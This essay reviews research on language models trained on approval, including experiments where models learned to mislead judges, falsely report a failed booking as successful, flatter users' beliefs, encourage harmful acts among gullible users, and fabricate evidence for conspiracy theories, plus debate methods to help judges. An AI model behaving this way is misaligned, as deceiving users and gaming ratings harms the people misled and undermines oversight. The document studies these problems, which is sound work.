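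A detector that examines a model's internal activity did little better than chance on the models from this experiment, although it had identified a deliberately deceptive model almost perfectly.

### Was the training realistic?

The main dispute is about whether a developer would train a model this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the set-up produced much of the effect. They found the problems when they ran the experiment's code, intending to build on it. They published their criticism on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and it later appeared at the 2026 edition of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had accepted the original paper.

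According to Wen and colleagues' list of inputs, the reward models in the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the text. So they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The model in training also saw little of the text, because the code cut each text to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check these openings, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the questions. In most cases the model could only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

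Their first run otherwise reproduced the original pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full text, replaced the Llama 2 model with Llama 3.1, and changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model judged the evidence more critically. With these changes, training on a prediction of human approval raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

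This is strong evidence that the original result depends on the set-up, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text cannot be the whole explanation, although they attribute the effect in this set-up entirely to it in their summary. They also counted a run as reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer wanted) only if accuracy fell. A model whose accuracy stays level can still become more persuasive, and they did not test their models on people.

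In a reply included in the LessWrong post, Wen's team say they deliberately chose flawed reward models to study the effects of flawed supervision, and never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate a judge without time to check a long document. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, though the richest companies may be able to avoid this.

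The reply is a better defence of the experiment as a study of bad supervision than of the original paper's description of a "standard RLHF pipeline". A hurried judge with the text at hand can still look up one quotation, but a reward model without the text can't check any. The criticism is about how the model learned to write its arguments, though, and doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the training.

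The two results also fit the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, in which extra attempts did harm only if the model couldn't produce a sound argument. A model that sees a tenth of the text usually can't find a sound argument, so it can raise its reward only by sounding better. Once it can read the whole text, being right becomes an easier way to earn approval. If this explanation is correct, sophistry is most likely on questions that are too hard for the model or for which it lacks the evidence, and those are also the questions where people most need to check its work.

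The programming experiment is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they wrote in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

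### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They think the evidence is better for ratings by users than for ratings by paid annotators. The 2025 episode in which GPT-4o became excessively flattering, described later, involved user feedback. Micah Carroll, one of the three critics, had helped lead an experiment on training with user feedback.

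In that experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), language models played the users. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters talked to them, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and learned from the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

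In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. Even with unlimited time to study the conversation, a user couldn't have discovered the lie, because the error didn't appear there. The simulated claw that hid the object from the camera posed a similar problem.

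In another setting, users described wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users respond this way, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave sensible advice to almost everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of 50 conversations would have had about a 36% chance of seeing none from the affected group. However, these users were easy to identify because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users may be harder to tell apart.

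The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had begun with safety training and found new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. The experiment shows that training can quickly find a judge's weaknesses if they exist. It can't show how common those weaknesses are in people, because the researchers built them into the simulated users, so it only partly answers the sceptical argument that they may be too rare for training to find.

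Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but made the chatbot score better on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy.

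Some of these measurements depend on a language model's verdict, which can vary with its instructions. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of outputs in several ways and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%, though the outputs came from a different kind of experiment. They also warn against inferring an intention to deceive from deceptive-looking behaviour. The ticket example doesn't require that intention, since false confirmations earned better ratings and training made them more common.

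### Rating the advice after the outcome

A user who rates advice immediately is rating her expectations, which the advice itself helped to form. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later ratings would avoid this problem. They built a simulated shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer could not. Another language model played the customer, chose a product or bought nothing, and rated the service.

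They scored each decision by its real value to the customer:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for a product that lacked what the customer needed
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who needed an 8K television and paid $1,000 for one when another cost $800 would score 0.8.

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but the real value of their decisions fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customers learn how the purchase had turned out before they rated the chatbot. After this training, the chatbot said that no television met the requirement, and the average value of customers'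 decisions rose above zero. In an online study with real people, the chatbots trained on later ratings also led to better decisions and higher satisfaction.

The method works because a chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television but not how many pixels it has. It needs an outcome that someone can observe, or at least simulate without relying on the chatbot's claims, which is feasible for shopping and restaurants. For an argument about a long-term policy, the outcome may take decades, and a simulation of it would depend on the same disputed theories that the judge was trying to assess.

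### Agreement with what the judge already believes

Sycophancy is a simple way to win approval because the judge has already supplied the conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as endorsing a false belief that the user's question reveals, and measures how often a model does this on such questions. Content vigilance offers little protection because a sycophantic answer fits what the judge already believes.

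Earlier studies by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in language models and, according to Williams and colleagues, some evidence that human feedback contributes to it. Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect on people, but Wen and colleagues point out that this part of the study used a model explicitly instructed to deceive, which makes it weaker evidence about ordinary training.

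Training on a faulty reward doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. In an experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before such training and 47.9% after it. The paper's remedy was to label each training example by how strict its evaluator was, then use the model with the label for a strict evaluator. This cut wrongful agreement to 21.6% on average, but the model learned to respond to the labels in only six of nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three. These figures don't show how many of the model's errors people would have noticed.

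People can also miss a correction when a model disagrees with them. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), online participants rated the accuracy of false statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a model's response. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was false. A developer who counts how often a model disagrees with false claims may therefore overestimate how often users learn that those claims are false.

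### Better judges, more time and larger models

Wen and colleagues list the narrow range of judges as a limitation. They did not compare novices with experts or vary the time judges were given.

Expertise helps, but experts still miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which AI models grade videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts how far they agreed with each judgement. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. The system had not been trained to win the experts' approval, so the errors had not been selected for being hard to see. The result can't be compared directly with the false positive rates above, because the tasks and the kinds of error differ. But it gives little reason to assume that experts catch most mistakes, even when a system hasn't been trained for their approval.

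More time should help when judges can use it to look something up. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had judged without a time limit, but it still led to the largest rise in false positives. Chandna and colleagues note that those people could not read the whole story, though they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward model learned to copy their verdicts without having the tool. Giving the original judges more time helps little if the reward model that replaces them can't check what they checked.

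The effect of larger models is harder to predict. In their main experiments, Wen, Williams and Liang trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, so it can win approval honestly more often, as Llama 3.1 did when it had access to the full text. But it may also be better at predicting which tests a judge will run, and developers will give it harder problems. Some researchers have tried to change the incentive by rewarding a model for answers that a weaker checker can verify, an approach called prover–verifier training, which is covered later.

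## Persuasion trials: what makes AI arguments work and whether listeners notice false claims

In the experiments on human approval, models became more convincing although nobody had asked them to persuade. Other researchers have made models persuasive on purpose and measured how much they change people's minds. Most of these trials use political questions with no agreed answer, so they can't show how often listeners accept a wrong conclusion. But they involve thousands of people instead of a few dozen, and in the largest ones researchers fact-checked the models' claims. They can show which features of an argument persuade people, and whether false claims persuade them less.

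### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

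The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

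The experiment used the reward model to select among finished replies, not for reinforcement learning. The reward model never changed the persuading model, so it could only pick replies that the persuading model already wrote fairly often. The experiment tests the best-of-many selection analysed earlier on real people. Its score was also closer to the real target than most are, because the reward model had learned from recorded changes of opinion rather than ratings of quality.

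| What changed | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Using a reward model to select replies made the two open models, which had 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, more persuasive. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from.

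The biggest change in the table came from OpenAI's own training. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but the newer one was more persuasive and much less accurate. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between them, so the comparison can't show that training for persuasion, or for approval, caused the errors. Still, the gap in persuasiveness is larger than the gain of about 1.6 points that the researchers expect from training a model with ten times as much computation.

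### Why more claims persuade

The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that campaigners regard well did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by asking about the listener's views. Adapting the argument to the individual listener added only 0.4 points.

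Much of this pattern is associated with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose by 0.3 points with each extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models. The reward model was not instructed to favour factual claims, but the replies it selected for the open models contained about one more claim per conversation.

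An automated fact-checker rated 466,769 claims. Its ratings of a sample correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate, but claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, compared with the usual 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. These conversations therefore contained six or seven inaccurate claims on average, compared with about one in the average conversation.

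The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, since the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the simplest explanation is that falsehoods are a by-product of quantity. A model that has to produce a twentieth fact may have run out of good ones, and a made-up fact is no less persuasive if listeners treat it like any other.

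### Training against simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning can search much further than a choice among 12 replies, but it needs many conversations, which are expensive to hold with people. Several teams have therefore used language models as the listeners. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards the persuader according to how much each argument shifts the simulated listener's agreement. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a fundraising model on simulated donors. They penalised the model when donors agreed to give and then changed their minds, which made such reversals rarer in the simulation.

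A model trained to persuade one listener may learn to persuade in general or learn only that listener's quirks. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters against a single simulated listener, a version of Llama, and then tested it on two others. The listeners stated their position on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". After three rounds of argument, the untrained model had moved the Llama listener by 0.21 points and the trained one had moved it by 0.38. The gains carried over to the other listeners, but very unevenly. The effect rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points with a Mistral listener, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen listener. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points without this training. Cheng and You also recruited 45 people, but they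 only judged whether the simulated listener changed its views in a reasonable way, and the trained model did not try to persuade them.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated listener a hidden psychological profile. It might resist because it was certain of its view, because the proposal threatened its identity, because it disliked pressure, or because it was torn. After every reply, a separate copy of the listener answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. The persuader earned reward for improving these answers and for the listener's final decision. On 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model and 35.8% for the best model trained only on the end of the conversation.

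The same experiment includes a small example of a score no longer serving its purpose. When the researchers doubled the weight on the three questions, the listener was just as favourable by that measure but agreed in only 30.0% of conversations. The persuader had learned to make the listener feel receptive without getting a decision.

The trained model also did well against two listeners that were not used in its training, winning full agreement from one in 75% of conversations and from the other in 45%. This suggests that it had learned more than the weaknesses of one model. It opened about 80% of its conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, then moved to concrete plans and requests for a decision, rather than piling up facts. The difference may be due to the subject, since the scenarios involved personal choices about matters such as healthcare and money. It may also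 be due to the researchers' rules for the listener, which became permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader used more than twice without progress. If so, the training adapted the model to a feature that the researchers had built in, as with the gullible simulated users described earlier.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with real people, who gave their opinion after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5. About half of the 84 people in this analysis barely moved. The others moved sharply at first, then drifted partway back. Language models told to play a listener did not reproduce these patterns and gave way too easily to a naive persuader. These models scored 65 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while records of real people scored 80 and a simulator that kept explicit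 probabilities for a set of related beliefs scored 81. The samples were small, and the scorer was itself a language model. The choice of simulator also changed which models looked most persuasive, which matters for anyone who trains persuaders against simulated listeners.

Liu and colleagues accept that success with human listeners is still an open question. The best evidence that optimisation for persuasion works on people therefore still comes from the 2025 reward model, which was trained on real conversations and was effective on new participants. It chose from only 12 to 20 replies at each turn, so we can infer little from it about what a long search would find.

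### AI against debaters and canvassers

A model may not need special training to out-argue people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after an exchange of up to ten turns with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI was one of several commercial models instructed to provide information.

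The human persuaders included skilled amateurs, competitive debaters and professional canvassers, all competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers selected the amateurs from the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

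| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a chat about something else (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also give AI's lead over the elite debaters as 6.0 points. This larger figure uses AI's average in the one experiment the debaters took part in, while the smaller figure uses its average over all three experiments to put every group in the table on one scale. AI evidently did better in the debaters' experiment than it did overall, with an effect of roughly 14 points instead of 13. The 6.0 figure is the better comparison of AI and the debaters under the same conditions, because that experiment assigned participants at random to one or the other.

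The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. For about eight hours, the debaters could talk to it, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

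AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and length. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. With AI held to the debaters' pace, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much it taught them also fell by about 12 points out of 100, twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them or how much they enjoyed the conversation.

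Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The number of claims, which a program can count, was enough to account for most of AI's advantage, so the result gives no sign of arguments that persuade for reasons nobody can identify.

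The figures don't fit this account perfectly, though. The coached debaters increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to only four or five. If only the number of claims mattered, the slower AI should have beaten them comfortably with its 12. They must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing their facts better or answering the other person's objections. The comparison of speeds has another weakness, because it changed the length, the delay and the number of claims at once.

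Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Correcting the false claims should change a judge's verdict if she weighs each claim, but if she is responding to the length of the list, a persuader could replace every claim with another and she would hardly notice.

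### Money and time

The fourth experiment measured donations because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose company had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The ratio of more than three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but the difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

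The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations in the policy experiments. Among the 2,782 people from those experiments who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children, whether with AI or with a canvasser, were not detectably more generous with a new bonus about four and a half months later. In the 2025 trials, by comparison, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

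This decay partly reconciles the trials with Mercier's view that people are hard to persuade, since a single conversation shifts people's views a good deal at first but only slightly in the long run. The trials also held people's attention for 14 minutes, which few campaigns can do. Neither the decay nor the difficulty of holding attention helps a developer who trains on immediate verdicts.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI kept 14% of its initial persuasive effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. The researchers had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave less time for counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. The result is some evidence that listeners were doing more than giving in to the volume of text, though the remaining effects are too small to support a firm comparison.

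### What listeners made of false claims

After each conversation in the 2026 experiments, participants said how much they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers compared these answers with the share of the partner's claims that their fact-checking program had found inaccurate. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the differences in suspicion.

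Listeners' apparent failure to notice false claims is hard to explain in other ways. Alert listeners had differences in accuracy to detect, because some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Errors by the fact-checking program would hide part of a real relationship, but even if half the variation in both measures were noise, the true correlation would be only about 0.10. Participants might also have noticed false claims but not accused anyone of lying because they took the claims for honest mistakes. In that case the false claims should have been less persuasive, but they were about as strongly associated with persuasion as the accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot.

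Content vigilance would produce much the same result, since most people have no prior beliefs about the cost of a particular housing policy for a false claim to contradict. Knowing more about the issue protected people only modestly, reducing AI's lead over human persuaders from 7.0 points among those who knew less to 5.4 among those who knew more. Listeners also had very little time to check claims. An AI that makes 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation leaves the listener about 23 seconds for each, including the time she needs to read the rest of the message and write her own.

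These results give some reason for comfort. AI persuades by offering many reasons, which is an old method that anybody can recognise. The results can be explained without assuming that AI exploits a hidden weakness in human psychology. The claims are in the transcript, and a program with a search engine can check them. If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a persuader with plenty of good evidence has no need to lie.

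But a method can be obvious to an analyst and still work on the person in the conversation. The listeners could see every claim but did not distinguish the true ones from the false, so their vigilance gave a persuader no reason to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the companies that build and deploy these systems than on their audiences. This is a problem when the companies train the systems on the audience's approval. A reward model that learned from such listeners would score a false statistic as highly as a true one, and the false one is easier to produce.

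The arguments in these trials are therefore unfathomable in the mildest sense, since listeners could have found the errors with more time or better tools. A rater who spent two minutes looking up each of 37 claims would need 74 minutes for one conversation. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned about £12 an hour whether or not they were misled. But Wen and colleagues' judges accepted invented evidence even though they earned more for correct verdicts.

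### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Researchers can check the claims in a political argument but not its conclusion, which is a matter of opinion. Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test, because most of them are false. A vigilant audience should be easier to talk out of them than into them.

Earlier trials by Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that short conversations with AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted. Later variations suggested that the conversations worked mainly because of the facts and evidence in them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would work when almost no facts were available. They recruited 472 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024,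 within days of the event, and 1,042 who held such views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to AI about the participant's own theory lowered belief in it by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. It also lowered belief more than reading a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment.

Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI could not rely on evidence as much as usual. Instead, it asked more questions, urged caution and distinguished unanswered questions from a cover-up. Claim density therefore can't be the only route to persuasion, even if it explains most of the advantage in political arguments. Two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the first attempt on Trump were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would be hidden. But a similar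 follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was slightly lower.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. A fact-checking program judged 91% of the theories false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

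| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | False claims | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was on average no more persuasive when it argued against conspiracies than when it argued for them. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The standard model supported this with fabricated evidence, and the participant finished 99% confident. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as less adversarial than the AI that argued against conspiracies, and as offering stronger arguments and more new information. They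 rated the two about equally unbiased, although a much larger share of the conspiracy-promoting AI's claims were false.

Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a conspiracy theory shifted 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. Arguments against a theory also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguments in favour had little effect on them. A company can also prevent the problem in the model itself, since GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

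The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds, which seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that fabrication added nothing. The difference in subject probably explains this. Both sides of a policy debate can cite true facts, so a persuader gains little by inventing more. Someone arguing that the government controls people with chemicals has few true facts to cite, and the case is weak without invented ones. The number of checkable claims bearing on the theory, averaged over both directions of argument, was about 12 or 13 in all three experiments, so the content of the claims mattered as well as their number.

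If that is right, listeners respond to what the evidence would show if it were true, but can't tell whether it is true. The AI that had to be accurate still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Its remaining false claims may have caused some of that increase, but accurate statements can also mislead when a speaker selects them to support one side.

After the first two experiments, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy talked to a second AI, which corrected the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending below where it had started. The participant who had become certain about the chemicals finished at 10%. Costello and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that such beliefs can be corrected, and people may recognise a bad argument once someone shows them what is wrong with it. But the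 correction was itself a persuasive AI conversation, and it came last, so we can't tell from this result alone whether participants understood the errors or were just persuaded again by the most recent speaker.

### Labels and training for listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that labelling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive, although they mention this only briefly and did not test it themselves. Many proposals for regulating AI would have companies add such labels, which might have helped people who can't judge the content to discount the source. Costello and colleagues similarly report that an AI's evidence against conspiracy theories also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. The evidence seems to matter more than who appears to be presenting it.

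This is not very surprising, because the words "written by AI" convey little about a speaker's competence, honesty or interests. A reader may take the label to mean that the author is well informed and impartial. A label showing who paid for the message, or how often the system had been wrong, would help her judge it better, but these findings do not cover such labels.

Teaching people how the systems work may do more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through training, then met persuasive AI agents in one of several scenarios. The exercise made their odds of being persuaded 42% lower. For example, if half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a group that did the exercise would be.

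The reduction appeared in every scenario, including those the paper classes as ethical, such as a request for a charitable donation and a hotel recommendation. Some signs suggest that participants became more discriminating, not just more suspicious. Those who agreed to donate gave more than donors in the control group, and people in the hotel scenario rated the agent as more truthful. But the exercise did not test whether participants could tell true claims from false ones. A judge who becomes equally doubtful of everything will accept fewer false claims but also reject more true ones, so her verdicts will be no better a guide for training.

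## Experiments that help the judge: debate, critics and training for checkable answers

Suspicion alone is not enough for judges to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Researchers have tried to help by giving them opposing arguments, a critic that looks for mistakes, or answers written to be easy to check.

Most of these experiments measure whether the help improves the judge's verdicts on arguments that nobody has optimised to get past it. If a developer then trains a model on the assisted judge's verdicts, the training will search for arguments that she accepts despite the help. An experiment can show how well the help works under such training only if its arguments come from the same kind of search.

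### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the text and quote from it, but the judge usually could not read it. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, either a person or a model, argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

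*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of this period as mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) adds that this was true when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate between stronger language models helped weaker judges. In another 2024 study, also led by Zachary Kenton, weak model judges were given tasks in which nothing was hidden from them, and they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

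Hiding the text from the judge probably explains much of the difference. A judge who has not read a story lacks facts, and two opponents who each quote the passages that suit them will supply many of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They infer that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

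A single adviser can leave out inconvenient passages. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors in the 2023 study happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the opposite result in a 2024 experiment with single advisers, where judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, urges caution about such comparisons because one early model judge believed the single adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, will be right half the time. Debate looks good in a comparison with that judge mainly because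 the judge did so badly with a single adviser.

A follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained the debaters to win and used a better-calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved, but no such link appeared for single advisers.

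This was real optimisation against a judge with help. The 2024 studies by Khan and by Kenton had used a milder form. According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, the researchers generated several arguments and kept the one that the judge or another model found most persuasive. But in all the experiments with a hidden text, the honest debater has a lasting advantage because it can quote the text's evidence for the right answer, whereas a debate about whether a policy is wise has no such text.

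### People as judges of debates

Two more recent experiments asked people about matters of fact without hiding a source text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of verdicts changed from right to wrong after a single adviser, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Since a little under two-thirds of verdicts in both groups had been right at the start, people abandoned about 36% of their correct verdicts after a single adviser and about 13% after a debate. They were also more likely to gain confidence in a wrong answer after a single adviser than after a debate.

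Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and chose scientific and technical subjects that few of them would know. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who believed such aircraft had never existed would expect the policy to have focused on exploratory research, but it restricted an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

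The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

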